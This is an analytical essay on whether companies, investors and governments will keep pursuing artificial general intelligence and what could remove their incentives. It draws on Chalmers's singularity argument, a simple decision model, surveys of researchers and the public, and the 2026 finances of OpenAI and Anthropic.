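# Will people keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, and what would remove their reasons to?

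## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build such systems. Investors pay for the work, and governments want their countries to lead it. Supporters expect new medicines, faster science and great wealth. Opponents fear mass unemployment, war, or loss of control, in which AI acts against human intentions in ways people cannot correct.

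Whether people keep pursuing AGI depends on the incentives of those who do the work, fund it and permit it. An incentive is anything that makes continuing look better to them than stopping. Someone can think AGI is dangerous for the world and still have an incentive to build it.

### What the words mean

Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, proposes a way to measure the idea. It splits cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would set the same tasks for an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what share of the people the system beats on each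 faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Good tests are still scarce for several faculties, including learning and attention.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old, scored 27% and 57%.

Companies have tended to define AGI in economic terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 reporters described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system's profits may not reflect its abilities, since one with a poor memory might earn the $100 billion and one that matched an educated adult on every faculty might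 lose money.

People also conflate AGI with superintelligence. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow task. On this view, AGI arrived years ago, because the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

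### Whether AGI is a definite target

Some researchers want the field to drop AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term gives a false impression of agreement among people who want different things. They describe a "goal lottery", in which money, fashion or luck determines a field's goal, regardless of the goal's scientific or social merit. They also describe a "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. They would prefer researchers to name many specific goals and spread computing power among them.

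Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a better definition of AGI that would avoid these problems. But they think people embrace AGI largely because they want one unifying vision for the whole field, and a better definition would not change that.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It treats AGI as a relation between a system, a set of tasks, the distribution of those tasks and a budget of resources. A claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't specify the other three.

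These criticisms of the concept seem right, but they do little to weaken the incentive to pursue AGI, because investors only need to expect large gains. A vague goal may even help. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that it does, because the promise that AGI is near keeps money flowing into computing infrastructure, and the belief that another company will build it anyway makes the effort look inevitable. Vagueness is a bigger problem for people who want to stop the pursuit of AGI, since a law or treaty has to specify which systems it forbids.

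*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a more thorough challenge. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that the important thing is power anyway, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people have always used tools to increase their power, and AI is another tool. They accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely but deny that its power must grow as a result.

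They also explain why AGI might keep receding. If AGI means performing every economically valuable task, the list of tasks keeps changing, because a task loses much of its value once a machine does it cheaply, and people move on to others. They expect the gains to come as people put AI to use, sector by sector over decades. If so, the first company to build a very capable system would gain less than its investors hope.

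In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the two judged the field nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. That judgement has held up poorly. Fourteen months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his main reason for wanting a "speed limit" on AI development was that such self-improvement may be near, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The two also argued that self-improvement, whenever it comes, would not by itself produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, such as slow institutions and the need for real-world trials.

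### The question since September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its newest frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". AGI no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and Brockman described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

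Whoever is right about the label, OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to *People must remain in control of the future*, which Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, published on November 30. The post also proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

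A forecast about whether anyone will "build AGI" now depends mostly on how AGI is defined. Developers have yet to decide whether to go on to superintelligence and whether to hand AI research over to AI. Handing over the research could change their decision about superintelligence, because a small lead may then compound into a large one, which would make falling behind more frightening.

### Who decides, and what they want

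Researchers choose what to work on and for whom. Companies choose which models to train and release. Investors supply the money for compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. Governments can fund the work, buy its products, regulate it or forbid it.

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, says that AI was until recently an academic field driven mainly by curiosity, and that researchers are "no longer in charge of the process". Discovery is still a motive, and companies also appeal to it. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* asked why anyone should build superintelligence at all, and its first answer was that the technology would lead to a much better world.

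Companies and investors pursue AGI for profit. *Keep the Future Human* argues that AGI could replace workers one for one, and that labour makes up a substantial share of a world economy of about $100 trillion. A firm that would never pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool might pay that to replace an employee. This argument comes from an opponent of AGI, but OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, lends it some support.

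Governments want economic and military power for their countries. OpenAI's November post says countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. The AI Now Institute calls the US government, under both Biden and Trump, the industry's "chief enabler". Keep the Future Human claims that military leaders in private meetings ask only how to get AGI first, but it offers no evidence of such meetings.

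Work on artificial general intelligence could continue after one motive disappears, because another can take its place. A researcher who cares only about discovery still needs funding, but if investors lost interest, a government might provide it.

### Chalmers's argument and what could defeat it

In *The Singularity*, written when few academics took the subject seriously, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out how human-level AI could lead to AI far more intelligent than people. He started from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 remark that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can.

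Chalmers uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises run as follows:

- Unless something defeats the process, people will create AI within centuries.
- Given AI, and again no defeater, AI+ will follow within decades.
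- Given AI+, and no defeater, AI++ will follow within decades more.

Chalmers supports the arrival of AI by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, and to the prospect of emulating a brain. The step to AI+ relies on methods that engineers can extend. If a learning algorithm reaches human level, for example, they can keep improving it. The argument depends most on the step to AI++, which requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% improvement led only to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 20% above its starting point. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability among humans produce very large differences in what they design. The philosopher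 David Thorstad calls this school's claims ambitious but notes that many people have defended them, including Good and Nick Bostrom.

The phrase about defeaters matters most to the question of whether people will continue. Chalmers reasoned that people will do something if they can, if they want to enough, and if circumstances are reasonably favourable. So when people don't do something they can do, either they lack the motivation or circumstances are unfavourable. His situational defeaters include a global war and a shortage of energy or money. His motivational defeaters include disinclination, where people no longer want to build AI+ or the AI+ systems decline to build successors. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though it was "far from obvious" to him that there would be any.

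He also counts active prevention, by legal, financial or military means, as motivational. That works for his purpose, since someone must be motivated to do the preventing. It is less helpful for asking what would remove a developer's reasons, because a company that a court has shut down may want to continue as much as before.

### When an actor stops

A plain rule covers the developer's side. An actor continues while its expected gain, minus expense and minus the harm it expects to bear itself, exceeds what it expects from stopping:

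G − C − H > S

Here G is the expected gain, C the expense, H the harm to the actor itself and S the value of stopping. S depends on whether rivals stop too. Let q be the chance that they do, M the value to the actor of stopping alongside them, and L the value of stopping while they go on. Then S = qM + (1 − q)L. The first-mover advantage is the difference in value between being first and watching a rival be first. When it shrinks, L rises.

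Some invented numbers show how this works. A company expects a gain of 100, an expense of 30 and harm to itself of 10, so continuing is worth 60. It puts M at 80, L at 30 and q at 20%, so stopping is worth 40, and it continues. Any one of these changes would reverse the decision:

| How the incentive ends | Value now | The company stops when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller gains (G) | 100 | G falls below 80 |
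| Higher costs (C) | 30 | C rises above 50 |
| Greater fear of harm to itself (H) | 10 | H rises above 30 |
| Less advantage in being first (L) | 30 | L rises above 55 |
| Assurance that rivals will stop (q) | 20% | q rises above 60% |

The table changes one quantity at a time, which makes assurance in particular look more effective than it is. If rivals stop, the gain from going on alone may also rise. If it rises far enough, racing is each side's best choice whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma), and assurance fails. Otherwise, restraint is each side's best choice as long as the others are restrained (a coordination game).

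H includes only the harm that the actor expects to bear. Damage to everyone else is an externality, which a purely self-interested company would ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor find this pattern in the history of American steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation, where companies raced to cut safety because others bore the cost of accidents. They argue that the races ended once regulation shifted that cost to the companies. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so the precedent offers little evidence about governments.

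Fear of harm is also a weaker reason to stop if a rival's system would do the same damage. The actor suffers that part of the harm whether it stops or not, so it appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. Chalmers met this reasoning when he discussed his argument with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Their consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only raise the chance of a foreign power creating it first.

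Prohibition can stop an actor for whom the inequality still holds. The line between prohibition and removing the incentive is not always sharp. A company can weigh a fine against its profits, so a fine belongs with higher costs, whereas officials who seize the hardware take the choice away. Because the motive remains under a ban, people keep looking for ways around it, and the ban has to last as long as the motive does. Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely, and some people think nobody can stop a valuable technology at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, call attempts to stop AI from spreading brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. Still, a ban that everyone expects to hold may remove some of the incentive, because it makes each actor more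 confident that its rivals have stopped.

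## What researchers, founders and the public say

People who explain why they work on AGI mostly talk about benefits to humanity or the pleasure of discovery, and hardly any mention money. Most of these statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that wants profit also has reason to talk about curing diseases. A few are unflattering to the speaker and deserve more weight.

### Discovery, cures and prestige

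Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his research on neural networks, once said he carried on despite his worries about AI because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The phrase echoes Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist in charge of the American atomic bomb project. Oppenheimer said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. NextDraft's *Sweet Surrender* includes this remark and reports that Hinton often paraphrased it. He had stopped doing so by the time he left Google in 2023, according to *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*.

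If Oppenheimer was right that scientists put off asking what to do about a technology until it works, earlier warnings do little to stop them. Hinton's career fits this, since his loudest warnings came after his methods had succeeded. Fortune (2024) described him as torn between the desire to achieve and the impulse to reflect on the consequences.

Curiosity may still be easier to satisfy than ambition. Someone who only wants to know how intelligence works can learn it from a rival's paper, and a pause that bound everyone would only delay them. Prestige goes mostly to whoever builds AGI first, so, like profit, it adds to the first-mover advantage.

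Curing disease is the usual public justification. *Keep the Future Human* says that academic researchers, when asked why AI was worth developing, would "somewhat vaguely" list new medicines, materials and science. The essay calls these goals admirable but questions whether they need AGI, since AI in general might be enough. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, supports that doubt. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that scientists cite it as an example of how a specialised system can speed up research.

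A defender of AGI can answer that specialists have to build each narrow tool separately, and that people die in the meantime. A system that could do all of a biologist's work would also help with diseases that have no such tool. The humanitarian case for AGI depends on how many years it would save compared with narrower tools, and on whether saving them is worth the extra risk.

### What AGI projects declare

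In 2017, Seth Baum made the first systematic count of AGI projects' declared goals in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, most with the stated goal of benefiting humanity or advancing knowledge. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the count with wider searches in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They used public sources and counted only goals that a project or its members had stated explicitly. A project could have more than one goal.

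Thirty-eight of the 72 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity. Twenty-six wanted knowledge or the intellectual achievement of building AGI. Five hoped to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, which could include the AGI itself. Only three named profit, although 45 of the projects belonged at least partly to companies. Eighteen gave too little information to classify. None said they wanted military advantage or to benefit the builders themselves, though earlier writers on AGI had discussed both motives. Prestige would presumably count as a benefit to the builders.

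Projects' stated goals depended heavily on whether they were corporate or academic. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectual ones. Humanitarian goals became somewhat more common between 2017 and 2020, mainly because there were more private companies. Companies may attract people who want to do good, or they may state humanitarian goals to appeal to recruits and regulators.

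Fitzgerald and colleagues think their figure for profit is probably too low, because several companies marketed AGI as a product without calling profit a goal. But three corporate projects, GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM, explicitly rejected profit. The counts also give every project equal weight, so OpenAI and DeepMind each count the same as a hobbyist with a GitHub page, even though the largest project had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the investment that followed it.

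### If someone else will do it anyway

Some people build AGI because they think someone worse would build it otherwise. Keep the Future Human attributes this belief to companies, which see themselves as responsible stewards of AGI's power, and to nations, which see themselves as guardians against hostile rivals. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If I don't do this work, someone else will do it at about the same time.
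2. That person will be no more careful than I am, and probably less.
3. So my refusal would make the world no safer, and might make it more dangerous.
4. I may therefore do the work, and perhaps I ought to.

Every competitor can believe it is the most careful, though at most one can be right. Even if a founder is right about this, joining the race may still raise the risk, because a new competitor can speed up the others by showing them which methods work, training people who later leave to join them, and frightening them into spending more.

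Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say a careless company would certainly build AGI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one would run a 10% chance. If the careful company enters and has a 30% chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. If its entry also makes everyone hurry, and the hurry adds four percentage points to each company's risk, the total rises to 21%. In general, entry helps only if

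p(r − c) > d

where p is the careful company's chance of winning, r and c are the risks under the careless and the careful company, and d is the risk that the extra hurry adds. Here the left side is three points, so the founder has to be confident that d is smaller than that.

The calculation also assumes that the careless company would have built AGI anyway. If there was a one in five chance that nobody else would build AGI, the risk without the careful company was only 16%. A founder whose entry made AGI certain would then raise the risk to 17%, even if it didn't change anyone's speed.

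The same questions apply to a single employee, though the effects are smaller. Leaving makes little difference if an equally good replacement is available, and more if the employee's skills are scarce, colleagues leave too, or the departure persuades outsiders that something is wrong.

Of some 70 projects active in 2017, 13 had stopped by 2020, including Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, according to the 2020 survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the decline in academic projects mainly to their leaders leaving, often for other AI work. Nobody took the leader's place in these small groups, but 15 new projects had started elsewhere, so the field as a whole did not shrink.

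The founders of the big AGI companies may have been harder to replace than they thought when they started, because AGI was then a fringe ambition. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) recalls that before deep learning took off, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Without a few believers, the field might have taken decades longer to turn to AGI. Their absence would be much less likely to cause such a delay now. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in late 2025, with over $53 billion in investment. The claim that someone else will build AGI anyway has become truer, partly because people acted on it.

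In a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) covered, those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. Believing that AGI is inevitable may lead people to support faster development, or people who like AGI may find it easier to believe that nothing can stop it. If the belief leads to the support, a credible halt by one major developer might change more minds than another warning about risk.

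There is also a moral objection, which holds even if everyone who turns down the job is replaced. A person may refuse to take part in something wrong whether or not the refusal changes the outcome.

### What AI researchers want

AAAI's survey, published in March 2025 with a report by 24 senior researchers, had 475 respondents. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

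The survey's best-known result on AGI is that 77% of respondents prefer to prioritise AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile "over the direct pursuit of AGI" (Salvaggio, 2025, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*). Teun van der Weij, in a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the share on the other side as 23%. The result concerns priorities, so the 77% can't all be counted as opponents of AGI. Some might want it later, or might expect it to come out of work on safer systems.

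Other answers in the same survey support the cautious reading. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, while 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who expect AGI to be far off have little reason to stop work on it now, so opposition to a pause may have softened as models improved. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI percentages may be based on far fewer than 475 answers.

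A larger survey asked directly about speed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in October 2025, report the views of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. They answered in October 2023. One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future:

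| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The question included the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." That removes the fear of falling behind, which is the main justification for racing. Even so, only 35% of respondents wanted to slow down, while 39% wanted to speed up. Competition can't explain why that 39% wanted more speed, so they must have expected faster progress to be better for people. Assurance about rivals would not be enough to make them want restraint. The question didn't offer stopping as an option, and "current speed" meant the speed in 2023.

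These researchers did not think AI was safe either. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. Over a third put the chance at 10% or more. But 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and many may have doubted that slowing down would reduce the danger.

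Wording had large effects on the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could outperform people at every task, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is a good reason to distrust small differences between surveys.

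Selection bias is harder to measure. Grace and colleagues compared response rates and found that most groups took part about equally often. But a survey of AI researchers misses everyone who stayed out of the field, and Salvaggio points out that students rarely train for a career they think is impossible or undesirable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that such surveys may include too many optimists, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

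The survey in Tech Brew's report was worded more bluntly, and its respondents gave more cautious answers. About four in ten said developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want somewhat faster progress and still reject "as quickly as possible".

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

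In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

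The Statement would still allow a company to build AGI, a system as able as an educated adult, if it stopped there. SiliconANGLE (2025) nevertheless described it as a call to suspend AGI, confusing AGI with superintelligence. The prohibition on superintelligence could last for decades, because Grace and colleagues found wide disagreement among the researchers they surveyed, and the field may take that long to reach a consensus on safety.

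The institute also released a poll that week. Pollsters interviewed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between September 29 and October 5, and weighted the results to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE, 64% thought that developers should suspend work on superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, or that it should never go ahead. That figure includes both people who want superhuman AI eventually and people who never want it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, according to a comment in the forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence*, started by the user plex (2025).

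Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the 64% figure. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, so an outside pollster's result is a useful check. They also report that about 60% of respondents in 2023 backed the institute's call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.

Older polls show how much results depend on the question and on who answers it. Well before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans for the Future of Humanity Institute about developing AI in general. In 2023 YouGov asked voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a year later Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to students, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports.

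| Question | Respondents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you support developing AI? | 2,000 Americans | 41% support, 22% oppose |
| Should extinction risk from AI be a global priority? | 1,001 US voters | 70% agree |
| The same sentence | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% agree |
| Should superhuman AI wait for proof of safety, or never go ahead? | 2,000 US adults | 64% agree |

The two groups who read the same extinction sentence differed by 30 points, though they also answered a year apart. Several things could explain why 41% supported AI but 64% supported holding back superhuman AI. The later question was asked years afterward, once ChatGPT had appeared, and concerned a more alarming technology. It also mentioned proof of safety, and few people will argue for releasing something before it is shown to be safe. In the same poll, the Future of Life Institute found that two-thirds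 thought advanced AI likely to do significant harm if developed "without proper safeguards", a phrase that similarly invites agreement.

Researchers responded differently to a similar condition, with 70 percent of respondents to AAAI's survey opposing a pause that would last until safety mechanisms are in place. Such a pause might have interrupted their own work, whereas most of the public would lose nothing they already have if superhuman AI never arrived.

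### What an answer costs

Researchers can call for safety work in a survey without committing to do it, and their answers reflect this. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. More than half called the problem of machines that do what people ask for, rather than what they want, very important or among the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. One respondent to AAAI's survey complained, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs", but those students might well give the socially approved answer if surveyed.

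Signing a public statement is riskier than answering a poll, especially when it may annoy the signer's employer, as with "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 statement by employees of AI companies. Pollsters could include a tradeoff by asking whether people would still want a ban if it meant slower medical research or a Chinese lead.

Few respondents decide whether to pursue AGI. Two-thirds of AAAI's sample worked mainly in universities, which, according to AAAI's report, do not develop the leading models. Voters can influence governments, but only if they care enough about AI to let it affect their vote, and agreeing with a statement in a poll is poor evidence that they do.

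The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do make such decisions. In May 2023 all three signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that YouGov later put to voters, and their companies kept building more capable models. The executives may not have meant it, or they may have believed that a rival would go ahead if they stopped. Outsiders could begin to tell which explanation is right only if rivals credibly offered to stop.

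## The money behind AGI and what happens when it is withdrawn

An executive who trusted every rival to stop would still have investors to satisfy and computing bills to pay. AI companies sell access to their models and use the revenue, and the promise of more, to raise capital. They spend it on compute to train better models, which attract more customers. By late 2026 this spending was large enough to show up in US GDP, and the companies had committed much of the money years ahead.

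### From customers to chips

Customers seem to move to whichever company has the best model. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models, several of which users disliked at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the same quarter, to $10 billion, as demand for its newer models and business products picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales pace was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

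Investors pay for expected growth. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued the five-year-old company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Seven partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. The total came to $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, based on share counts Anthropic (2026) published.

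Google and Nvidia also sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so some of their investment may come back to them as sales. This gives suppliers their own reason to keep developers in business, and makes it harder to tell how much demand comes from outside the industry.

Most of the spending happens further down the chain, at the companies that build data centres and the companies that equip them:

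| Latest quarter reported | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, revenue | $10 billion |
| Anthropic, revenue | $16.8 billion |
| Nvidia, revenue | $115.8 billion |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending | Over $210 billion |

The rows overlap because the four big companies buy many of Nvidia's chips. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year and that about 93% of it came from data centres. Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion was more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure for the four companies, from Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), was 84% higher than a year earlier, but it includes data centres for ordinary cloud computing, search and advertising.

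Until recently such companies could pay for all this from what they earned. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by those four and Oracle is projected to reach $800 billion or more in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. That would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans. Much of the debt sits in separate entities that own the data centres, so a company can appear to have little debt while owing rent for decades.

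### Why stopping is expensive

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares, gives the clearest picture of what a developer owes. It lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion of this, or 70%, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its cash and short-term investments rose from $122 billion before the share sale to about $240 billion after it, which covers a little over half of the $441 billion. The rest has to come from customers or more investors.

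Commitments like these lower the value of stopping. In the invented example from the first section, continuing was worth 60 to a company after an expense of 30, and stopping was worth 40. If the company has to pay 70% of that expense even if it stops, stopping is worth only 19. The gap roughly doubles, from 20 to 41, although AGI is no more valuable than before.

The contracts give the company a strong reason to stay in business, but a weaker reason to keep training more capable models. If it stopped training them, it could still use the computers to serve its existing models, or let someone else use them.

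Shareholders add to the pressure. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that the market would punish executives for slowing down, even if they sincerely want to. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Dario Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. OpenAI did postpone its own share sale.

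Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to compel the company, though. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its seven founders hold a special class of shares that leaves them in control. The founders could accept a lower share price. But a low price makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock, and a developer that can't do either will probably fall behind.

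### What investors are asked to believe

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential market was worth over $30 trillion. Dina (2026) points out in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that SpaceX, which also builds frontier models, had claimed $28.5 trillion before its own share sale. The American economy produces about $34 trillion a year. Market estimates this large make sense only if companies build something close to AGI.

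Investors can buy the shares without believing the $30 trillion figure. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion would be justified by revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of providing the service. Anthropic already seemed to be keeping about 44%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, the revenue needed would rise proportionally to roughly $540 billion to $700 billion. That is eight to ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but only about 2% of the claimed market.

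The return on buying Anthropic's stock depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows in the near future. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated a buyer's return over ten years at a price of $2 trillion, which investors then expected. If the third quarter's slowdown continued, revenue next year would be about $82 billion and the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than from a government bond. If revenue reached $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Both cases assume that revenue then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. The actual offer price of $83 a share was a quarter lower, which improves the buyer's odds, but a buyer at that price was still betting on growth that few companies have ever sustained.

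### Whether the spending needs AGI

Today's models already bring in more than they cost to run, at least for Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. It reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year, but that excludes the cost of the shares it gives employees. Without the adjustments, it made an operating loss of $693 million, Nolan reports. The headline loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. OpenAI is in a worse position. Its losses widened in the third quarter, and the Wall Street Journal judged it "far off from profitability" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

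The benefit to customers is harder to find in national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The staff did most of the analysis in June, so they may have missed some recent growth.

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised American GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but he finds that it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices, which makes people richer and readier to spend, the effect is about 0.6%, or some $200 billion a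 year.

Furman's estimate is tiny compared with a $30 trillion market, but it counts only the demand that builders and shareholders create, not what AI does for its users. It allows for enormous gains later, but implies that most of the growth the boom has produced so far depends on people expecting AI to pay off. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

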